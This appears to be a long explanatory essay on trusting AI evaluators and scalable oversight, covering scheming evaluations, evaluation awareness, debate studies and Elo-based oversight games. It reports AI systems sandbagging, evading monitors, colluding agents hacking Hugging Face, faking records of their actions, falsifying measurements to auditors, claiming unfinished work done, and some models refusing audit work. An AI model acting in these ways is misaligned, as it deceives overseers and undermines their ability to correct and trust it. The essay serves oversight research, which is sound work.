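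A confused evaluator and one that is colluding can look the same from outside. Suppose an untrusted model puts an innocent-looking 20-word phrase in its output and its evaluator raises no alarm. The phrase may have confused the evaluator, in which case training on similar phrases might solve the problem. But the evaluator may also have recognised the phrase as a signal and cooperated. It could then do well in training by reporting every phrase that looked like a test, while still ignoring the real one.

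Using a second copy of the untrusted model as its evaluator removes the difference in competence between the two, but the evaluator is still untrusted. A developer who fears that the model will sabotage its work has the same reason to fear that the copy will hide the sabotage.

Being trusted also doesn't make a model safe against misuse. The label concerns what the model might do on its own account, and a model far too limited to scheme might readily help a criminal. A model can also become safer against misuse while good evidence against scheming becomes harder to get, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), but it is harder to monitor.

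### Planning over many forward passes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one run through the network, called a forward pass. Shlegeris assumed that a scheming model would have to plan its strategy within a single pass. Under this assumption, a developer could ignore a common problem with capability tests, that a model may fail by itself but succeed with better tools or more room to work. If fine-tuning could not get the model to give the right answers directly, the developer was probably safe.

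A commenter objected that a sufficiently intelligent model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behaviour succeeds, could learn to spread its planning over many passes. The commenter accepted the assumption for models trained only to predict text and those at GPT-4's level, but was unsure how long it would last. The danger would be greatest if developers gave models a scratchpad that people couldn't read. Shlegeris agreed that his argument depended on models not having secret scratchpads.

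Since then, companies have built reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models learn through reinforcement learning to refine this thinking, try different strategies and notice their mistakes. These models now routinely plan over many forward passes, so a quiz that allows only immediate answers would badly underestimate what they can work out.

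People and monitoring systems can still mostly read the chain of thought, so it isn't the secret scratchpad the commenter feared. A model might be able to plan a deception only by writing the plan where someone would see it. That would be a weaker reason to trust the model than if it couldn't plan a deception at all, and it would hold only while the chain of thought stayed readable and someone was reading it. A developer would have to give the quiz twice, with and without a chain of thought, to check whether the model has this limitation.

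OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that this ground is weakening. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the model still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

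These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they aren't evidence that it would try to without being told. But they still count against trusting Astra on the grounds that it is incapable of scheming, because that argument depends only on ability.

### What system cards say about the ability to scheme

Apollo Research's web page *Scheming research* summarises the group's contributions to system cards since 2024. The conclusions about several OpenAI models show how the argument has changed.

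| Date | Model | What Apollo concluded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming |
| December 2024 | o1 | Capable of basic scheming when the prompt supplies the goal |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of sabotaging AI research, above human baselines |
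| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |

Shlegeris's 2023 standard was whether a model could think through deception at all. By that standard, o1 was already hard to trust at the end of 2024. Apollo's conclusion about GPT-5.2 a year later is about a higher standard, whether the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming. A model may be able to scheme but still be too clumsy to do great damage. Unlike Shlegeris's standard, this one also depends on the evaluator, since a plan that fails against a careful evaluator might work against a careless one.

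The conclusions for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compare them with other models. GPT-5.5's baselines included GPT-5.3-Codex, the model with the near-perfect sabotage scores. Finding that a new model is about as risky as an untrusted one is not a reason to trust it. Small increases in risk could also add up over several releases, even if none was substantial by itself.

The published conclusions no longer include the claim that both models are incapable of catastrophic scheming, though Apollo may still believe it. This was the claim that could have made a model trusted on Shlegeris's grounds.

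### When a model recognises the test

Developers who can't show that a model is incapable of scheming usually rely on how it behaves in tests. Test behavior is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside tests. This is doubtful when the model can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a training method significantly reduced covert misbehaviour in stress tests but did not eliminate it. Apollo notes that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results.

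For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in a situation it recognises as a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 60%, they will measure 4%. The model would appear to misbehave half as often, though its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

Later results are no more reassuring. Apollo found strong evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with evidence of sandbagging. In May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's deferred subversion tests. But OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's finding that, on one of the sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5 mentioned in 52% of samples that this might be a test of its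 alignment. Apollo could not easily tell whether the model had no inclination to sandbag or had recognized the test.

Researchers mostly measure evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions it in its chain of thought. OpenAI does the same with what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A model with better control over its chain of thought could recognise more tests and mention fewer of them. In a correction to Astra's system card six days after its release, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

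Evaluation awareness also weakens the case for trusting a model because recognising a test takes situational awareness, one of the abilities Shlegeris's quiz was meant to measure. A model would be trusted for lacking this ability, and one that often recognises tests has shown that it has some of it.

### Other grounds for trust

OpenAI relies heavily on behaviour. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research there, told reporters that when models can do more autonomously, "we have to be able to trust them more", and that OpenAI had therefore taken care to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended, Axios reports. By Shlegeris's argument, developers have less reason to trust a model as it becomes more capable. Both can be right, because Glaese is describing how much trust a capable model's work requires, while Shlegeris is describing how much trust the evidence supports.

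In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a good reason to prefer Astra for such work, but it is weaker evidence that Astra isn't scheming, because a competent schemer would also avoid being flagged. In a July 2026 study, Apollo examined whether models misbehave less because they are becoming aligned or because they are getting better at whatever they think their grader rewards. Apollo found that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking.

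In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was, so a low rate of deception under one set of instructions may not hold under another. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than the older o3, but it still sent falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools.

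Thousands of clean runs can't fully establish that a model is trustworthy, but one clear case of it working against its developers would be enough for them to withdraw their trust. Bad behaviour still needs interpretation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wants independent investigators to ask after an incident whether the agent took active steps to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, it also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

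Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave. Its methods are hard to check because researchers have no collection of confirmed schemers to test them on, so they train models to misbehave and look for signs of it. A method that catches these artificial schemers may miss one that developed in ordinary training. OpenAI's findings on Astra led it to call for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought, but that doesn't mean such methods work yet.

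A model might also be trusted because models of its kind are very unlikely to scheme in the first place. Someone suggested to Shlegeris that models trained only to predict text might have no chance of being deceptively aligned. He was unsure about that case but thought the kind of argument was reasonable. A reader replied that these models learn to imitate people, who often pretend to share their employer's goals more than they do. A model could pick up that habit from its training text without working out a strategy of its own. This objection makes "no chance" hard to defend, though it doesn't refute the argument for every model.

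### Older models as reference points

If incapability remains the best evidence that a model can be trusted, the most capable trusted model may be a fairly old one, or a new one of about the same ability. *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, a forum post on future safety research, predicts that the best trusted models will eventually be much more capable than those available when it appeared, but finds it plausible that they won't be, especially if AI advances quickly.

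Such models would be useful for more than evaluating other models. To test whether a technique can detect misalignment, researchers might train one copy of a model to misbehave subtly, leave another copy alone and see whether the technique can tell them apart. If the untouched copy was already misaligned, the comparison can't show whether the technique works. The researchers therefore need to start with a model they trust, even if it is weaker than the models they want to examine.

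Trusted models can also help expose sandbagging. If three trusted models of increasing size score 20, 35 and 50 on a test, we might expect a much larger untrusted model to score around 65. If it scores 48, it may be holding back, but it may also have reached a real limit, so the result is only a reason to investigate. The comparison would be far less useful if the smaller models might be sandbagging too.

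A trusted model from several years earlier is a fixed reference as long as its developer keeps a copy, unlike the baselines in recent system cards. Apollo, for example, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its immediate predecessors, so the baseline changes with each release, and those predecessors are themselves untrusted. The older model can still stop counting as trusted if someone finds a way to elicit more capability from it, so a careful developer would retest it as prompting and tools improve.

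### METR's choice of evaluator

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, to investigate. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

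Sol was a strange choice of evaluator because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Nearly all the rest were copies of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use. Sol was untrusted in a stronger sense than usual, because there was direct evidence that it would join in activity it knew to be out of scope. This does not prove scheming, since in the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to tamper with their transcripts aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. Apollo's favourable comparison of Sol with earlier models, published two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, is consistent with the incident because it concerned catastrophic scheming.

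There were other warning signs about Sol as an analyst. The news site Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Sol anticipate how it might be monitored and take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 did to avoid the checks. Forkast also cites a case from OpenAI's system card in which Sol claimed to have completed work it had not done.

The investigators had practical reasons to use Sol anyway. OpenAI gave them free access, and the analysis used about $400,000 in credits. A weaker model might have been easier to trust, but it would probably have been worse at following transcripts that Sol itself had trouble following. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the investigation, though he thinks this will probably change. So he, too, was judging how likely sabotage was, because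 the incapability argument he had helped develop could not be used for a model like Sol.

Most of the problems Wijk and colleagues found were failures of competence. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An automated search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of their own actions, but it missed a case the investigators already knew about, so they treated 96 as a minimum.

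Other problems are harder to classify. One of the hacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it partly excused the behaviour because other agents on the message board had approved it. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues saw no direct lie from either agent and had no evidence of intent. Wijk's explanation, in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". But an agent protecting its fellow agents could have written much the same analysis.

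The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them to see how complete their data were. They also compared reconstructed times with exact times for 20 actions. These checks worked because someone could establish the right answer. The analysis agents' interpretations, which ran to well over a thousand pages, were much harder to check. The investigators acknowledge that their method was not robust to deception by these agents and that they might not have detected it.

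Researchers can measure an evaluator's competence more directly if people have already labelled the transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave several models, including GPT-6 Astra, agent logs in which METR's reviewers had marked misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work.

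Even with these good scores, people would still have to check many flagged transcripts. If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, the evaluator would catch 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one in seven flagged transcripts would contain sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested don't look feasible for uses that require catching nearly every case.

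A high score on this test is still not evidence that an evaluator is trustworthy. A model could label old, harmless logs correctly but lie in a real investigation to protect other agents. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study the related question of whether a model will faithfully audit another model from the same company.

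## Measuring the capability gap between evaluator and evaluated model

An honest evaluator can still fail if it is much less capable than the model it checks. Developers therefore want to know how large the capability gap is and how large a gap the evaluator can handle. Researchers express the gap as a ratio of training compute, a difference in benchmark scores or a difference in Elo ratings. The same gap can look small on one of these scales and large on another.

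### Training compute and benchmark scores

OpenAI compared its weak-to-strong models by the ratio of their training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model. A developer knows this ratio before testing either model. But compute is an input, so using it to measure a capability gap assumes that training was equally efficient for both models. That is plausible for models of one family trained on similar text by the same methods, but much less plausible for an old model and a new one, or for models from different companies.

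Parameter count is a worse substitute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it an ambiguous measure of capability, because the most efficient way to spend compute is to increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. Suppose a model has ten times as many parameters as its evaluator. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the larger model took about ten times the compute. If it was trained on ten times as much text, it took about a hundred times the compute and is probably much more capable.

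A difference in benchmark scores is closer to what people mean by a capability gap, because it compares what the models can do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes each pair of models by the share of problems each solves alone. On a set of abstract puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 12.5%, a gap of 50 points. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and Qwen3.5-35B 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points.

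The Gemini and Qwen gaps were measured on different tests, so they don't show that the Gemini models are six times further apart than the Qwen models. Even on a single test, equal differences in score can mean different things. A model that improves from 50% to 60% cuts its mistakes by a fifth, while one that improves from 89% to 99% cuts them by ten elevenths. If both models score close to 100%, the test can't separate them.

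Benchmark scores usefully show each model's level as well as the gap between models. For example, Gemini 3 Flash failed seven of eight puzzles, whichever model we compare it with. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, also show a model's level.

### Why an Elo rating gives no level

An Elo rating comes from wins and losses. If E_G is the evaluator's rating and E_H is its opponent's, the evaluator's chance of winning is

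p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. An evaluator rated 100 points below its opponent wins 36% of the time, one rated 200 points below wins 24%, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions from chess.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. If we added 1,000 points to every player's rating, the predictions would stay the same. Zero therefore has no meaning on this scale, and a player rated 1600 is not twice as good as one rated 800. Models rated 1200 and 1600 could both be beginners or both be better than any human, as long as the stronger one wins ten games out of eleven.

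Researchers can set the zero point of a rating scale by choosing a reference player. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates AI agents by simulating matches between them, then subtracts the rating of an agent that acts at random. A rating of 800 therefore means 800 points above random play. This gives each agent a kind of absolute level, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with a person or whether it could do anything dangerous.

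The same study links Elo to training compute. The best rating that agents reach with compute C follows

Elo(C) = d × log10(C) + a

where d and a are numbers fitted to the results for each task. For two agents, a cancels out, and the difference in their ratings is d times the logarithm of the ratio of their compute. If d were 150, ten times the compute would bring 150 points and a hundred times would bring 300. A compute ratio can therefore be converted into an Elo gap, but only for the task on which someone has measured d. These tasks were reinforcement learning problems for a single agent and had nothing to do with oversight.

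Running a model with more compute can also create an Elo gap. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that independent sampling, in which a model makes many separate attempts and keeps the best, gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one copy of a model makes ten attempts and another makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the copy with ten attempts wins ten times out of eleven, which is a 400-point gap by the Elo formula. This gain depends on someone being able to pick out the best attempt, which is often the hard part of oversight.

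Elo also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order. If A beats B at odds of ten to one, and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at a hundred to one. Models that are good at different things can break this pattern.

### Oversight as a game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo to estimate how often a weaker evaluator succeeds against a stronger opponent. Fourteen language models played four games against one another, both as the evaluator (the "Guard") and as its opponent (the "Houdini").

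Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Each model also has two ratings for each game, one as evaluator and one as opponent. These two ratings are separate because a model that is good at hiding something may be bad at finding what another model has hidden.

Engels and colleagues then asked how a game rating depends on general ability. They expected a curve with three parts:

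- **Incompetence.** Below some general rating g₁, a model can't really play, and small improvements don't help. A toddler who is slightly cleverer than another still loses every game of chess.
- **Payoff.** Between g₁ and a higher rating g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line. If the slope α is 2, 100 points of general ability bring 200 points in the game.
- **Saturation.** Above g₂, a model already plays as well as anyone can. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

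Between the two plateaus, a player's game rating rises linearly with its general ability g. The rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), where E₁ is the rating of a player too weak to play competently, g₁ is the general ability at which ratings start to rise, and α is the slope. On either plateau, two models can differ by 200 points in general ability and still be equally good at the game.

Engels and colleagues tested the idea with a counting game. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. The language models wrote programs to play it. All three parts of the curve appeared, with some irregularities among the weaker models.

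The four oversight games were more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers discuss and vote to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and has to pick the correct answer, and the debaters count as the judge's opponents. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program and the evaluator has to notice it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who wins.

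| Game | Evaluator's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Predicted success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

### Where the success rates come from

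The success rates in the table are predictions for a gap of 400 points. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were that far apart. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the measured ratings and calculated the success rates by assuming that the lines continue without a plateau.

The predictions also cover nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for the steps. Engels and colleagues calculated this product for one to 20 steps and reported the highest value. According to the same lines, a developer who used a different number of steps would have a lower success rate.

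More steps help only in some games. In a game where players of equal general ability are evenly matched and each point of general ability brings one point in the game, an evaluator 400 points behind its opponent wins 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them in ability creates two steps of 200 points, each with a 24% chance of success, and lowers the overall chance to 6%. If the rules instead favour the evaluator by 400 points, it wins 50% of the time in a single step. Adding the halfway model then gives a 76% chance of success at each step and raises the overall chance to 58%.

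Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent but acknowledge that real errors may compound from one step to the next. The scheme also relies on a different kind of trust from Shlegeris's. The halfway model is trusted because a weaker model oversaw it successfully, even though it may well be capable of scheming. If that oversight missed something, every later step starts from a bad evaluator.

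At a gap of 400, the predicted rate for Debate is 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Elasky and colleagues cite it as the highest of the four rates, but the other games have a much lower baseline because random players almost never win them.

The study's abstract adds that success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. This finding comes from keeping the starting evaluator fixed while making its opponents stronger, which widens the gap. The researchers' blog post about an earlier version, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, says the win rate quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of around 1,000 Arena points. The later paper's prediction for Debate instead levels off near 50%, the rate for guessing. Neither calculation shows what happens when both models improve and the gap stays the same.

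All of these rates are for a single run of oversight. If oversight has to be repeated and any failure is permanent, even a small failure rate becomes a large risk over many runs. With a 1% chance of failure per run, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 runs.

### The same gap at different levels

Researchers can use the fitted lines to calculate what happens when the evaluator and its opponent both improve by the same amount. In a hypothetical game, an evaluator with general rating g has a game rating of 0.5g, and an opponent with general rating g has a game rating of g − 900. The opponent's general rating is always 400 points higher than the evaluator's.

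| Evaluator's general rating | Opponent's general rating | Evaluator's game rating | Opponent's game rating | Evaluator wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1400 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1400 | 1800 | 700 | 900 | 24% |
| 1800 | 2200 | 900 | 1300 | 9% |

The gap in general ability is the same in every row, but the evaluator's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eleven. This happens because each extra point of general ability raises the opponent's ability in the game by one point and the evaluator's by only half a point. A developer who always kept its evaluator within 400 points of the evaluated model in general ability would be less safe with each generation.

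With a constant general gap, whether the evaluator wins more or less often as both models improve depends on which line is steeper. If the evaluator's game rating were g − 300 and the opponent's 0.5g, the same three pairs would give the evaluator win rates of 50%, 76% and 91%. A general gap gives the same win rate at every level only if the two lines are parallel. Of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, only Backdoor Code has a steeper line for the opponent, as in the table. In the other three, the evaluator should win more often at a constant gap as both models improve, if the lines continue.

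The general ratings work as levels here only because the two lines connect them to performance in the game. If Chatbot Arena added 500 points to every model's rating, the lines would shift by 500 points too, and the win rates would not change. A rating of 1800 alone does not show whether a model is better or worse than a human expert.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Chatbot Arena ratings depend on which replies people prefer, and people may prefer a reply because it is friendly or well laid out. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains some of the irregularities in the counting game, but they consider the ratings a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of overall ability.

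The games involve role-play in which the researchers prompted the models to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive during training might do it differently and better. In Wargames, a model only has to describe an escape, which the narrator judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play.

In Wargames, more capable models were hardly any better at escaping, even after the researchers changed the rules to let ability matter more. General ability may be of little use for escaping, but it seems at least as likely that the game gives a capable model too few ways to use it. If so, this result would be a poor guide to whether ability helps in a real escape.

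The straight lines are also doubtful outside the range of the tested models. The line for Backdoor Code looks worst for evaluators, but it may be one of the least reliable to extend. More capable opponents did better at Backdoor Code because they more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, and their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. Once a model can almost always write a working fault, its rating should level off unless it also learns to hide the faults better.

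*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites Engels and colleagues as finding that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. This fairly summarizes their predictions, but the rate of decline depends heavily on the game, and the strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

### Weaker judges in debates

A model's general ability only roughly predicts how well it oversees another model. Elasky and colleagues had a judge decide whether a stronger model's answer was correct. In the basic setup, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, the judge also heard from a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

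| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solve rates (%) | Gap (points) | Judge's gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 and 65.2 | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 and 59.0 | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 and 52.0 | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 and 28.8 | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 and 12.5 | 50.0 | +14.0 |

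The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same capability gap on the same problems, but debate clearly helped only the Qwen judge. That judge's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The small changes for the gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge were not significant.

The judge benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was true of three pairs, and in those the judge's score rose to within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain. All the stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference doesn't explain why only some pairs benefited.

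The judges that benefited from the critic also checked its claims themselves. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what it had been told. A developer could test in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the models' absolute capability may matter too. The results come from code and logic puzzles, which have answers that can be checked, and may not carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

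*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and the judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when people heard from a single adviser arguing for one answer.

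AI judges varied much more. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma 3 4B had a statistically significant drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues consider humans and small open models to have the largest capability gap with the debaters, yet debate helped the humans and made Gemma much worse. They estimate the gaps between models from benchmark leaderboards, which they call a limited measure.

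The title of their paper slightly overstates the contrast. The people had more room to improve than GPT-5.2 because so many of them started out wrong. When the researchers gave AI judges equal numbers of true and false beliefs, GPT-4o improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Debate improved the people's accuracy, but only to moderately better than guessing, so they were still not reliable judges.

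Changing the debate procedure can partly make up for a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts and may learn to fool the judge. With two speeches per debate, a weakened judge was much less robust than the normal one. Adding a third speech, a rebuttal, made the model trained with the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and two speeches. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured only the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

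### Evaluators built for oversight

If general ability is a poor guide to oversight skill, developers might be able to train a model for oversight without making it more capable in general. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, points to many cases where feedback from a small specialised verifier improved a strong language model in some respect.

In the invented game above, an ordinary evaluator with a general rating of 1000 has a game rating of 500. Suppose specialised training raised its game rating to 900 without changing its general rating. It would then have an even chance against an opponent with a general rating of 1800, although anyone who looked only at the 800-point gap in general ratings would expect it to lose badly.

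In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, proposed a specialised evaluator on a much larger scale. It would first learn from a huge number of experiments on the model it is meant to oversee. It would then practise on oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the overseen model is hiding an objective. This is a research plan, and it is not yet known whether such an evaluator would oversee better than a general model.

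Each experiment would be a short program. In Steinhardt's example, the program tests for sandbagging by generating 20 tasks and giving them to the evaluated model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without. Another model rates the technical skill of the replies from 0 to 10. The program reports sandbagging if the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The oversight model would learn to predict the results of such programs, including which kinds of task bring out the behaviour.

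Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running the program gives the true result. But the test can miss real differences in performance. The model that rates the replies may overlook a subtle drop in quality. An evaluated model that recognised all 20 tasks as tests, with or without the label, could also sandbag on all of them, and the program would find no difference.

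## Labels tied to human performance

The meaning of the absolute label "human-level" depends on which people and tasks someone chooses for the comparison, what time and tools those people get, and how often the model must succeed.

A model's label can reverse depending on which people it is compared with and how much time they have. On the reading test in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, the model was clearly better than people who had no time to read the story and clearly worse than experts who had time to read it.

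### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that compares AI systems with percentiles of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. One account described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but Morris and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

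| Level | Minimum performance | Examples at a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go |
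| Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish at chess, AlphaFold at predicting protein structures |

To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach the percentile for that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. It only has to show that it can do the tasks, even if it is never deployed. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". They judged it Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

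"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the scale compares a model's English writing only with that of literate, fluent speakers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes a comparison with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

A model's percentile can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 adults take a Portuguese translation test, and 50 of them speak Portuguese. A model that beats all 950 non-speakers and 10 of the speakers is at the 96th percentile of the whole sample but the 20th percentile of the speakers, which is below Competent on the 2023 scale. Someone deciding whether to replace a translator needs the lower figure. The higher one is more useful for judging whether a model has the range of abilities that people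 in general have. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses another standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

A label based on performance on "most" tasks also doesn't show how a model performs on the rest. Suppose model A is at the 95th percentile on six of ten tasks and the 30th on the other four, while model B is at the 60th on all ten. If "most" means more than half, A is Expert and B is only Competent. But A would do badly at any job that depends on one of its four weak tasks, and B might do that job adequately.

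Morris and colleagues expected abilities to be uneven and recommended that developers publish each model's mix of levels. They also warned that the order in which a model acquires skills may matter for safety. Strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that doesn't yet have strong ethical reasoning, and an overall level doesn't show which the system acquired first.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose grading breadth as well. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they criticise the 2023 scale for treating every system as either narrow or general, and replace that division with five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. This would help with models A and B, though someone would still have to list the tasks.

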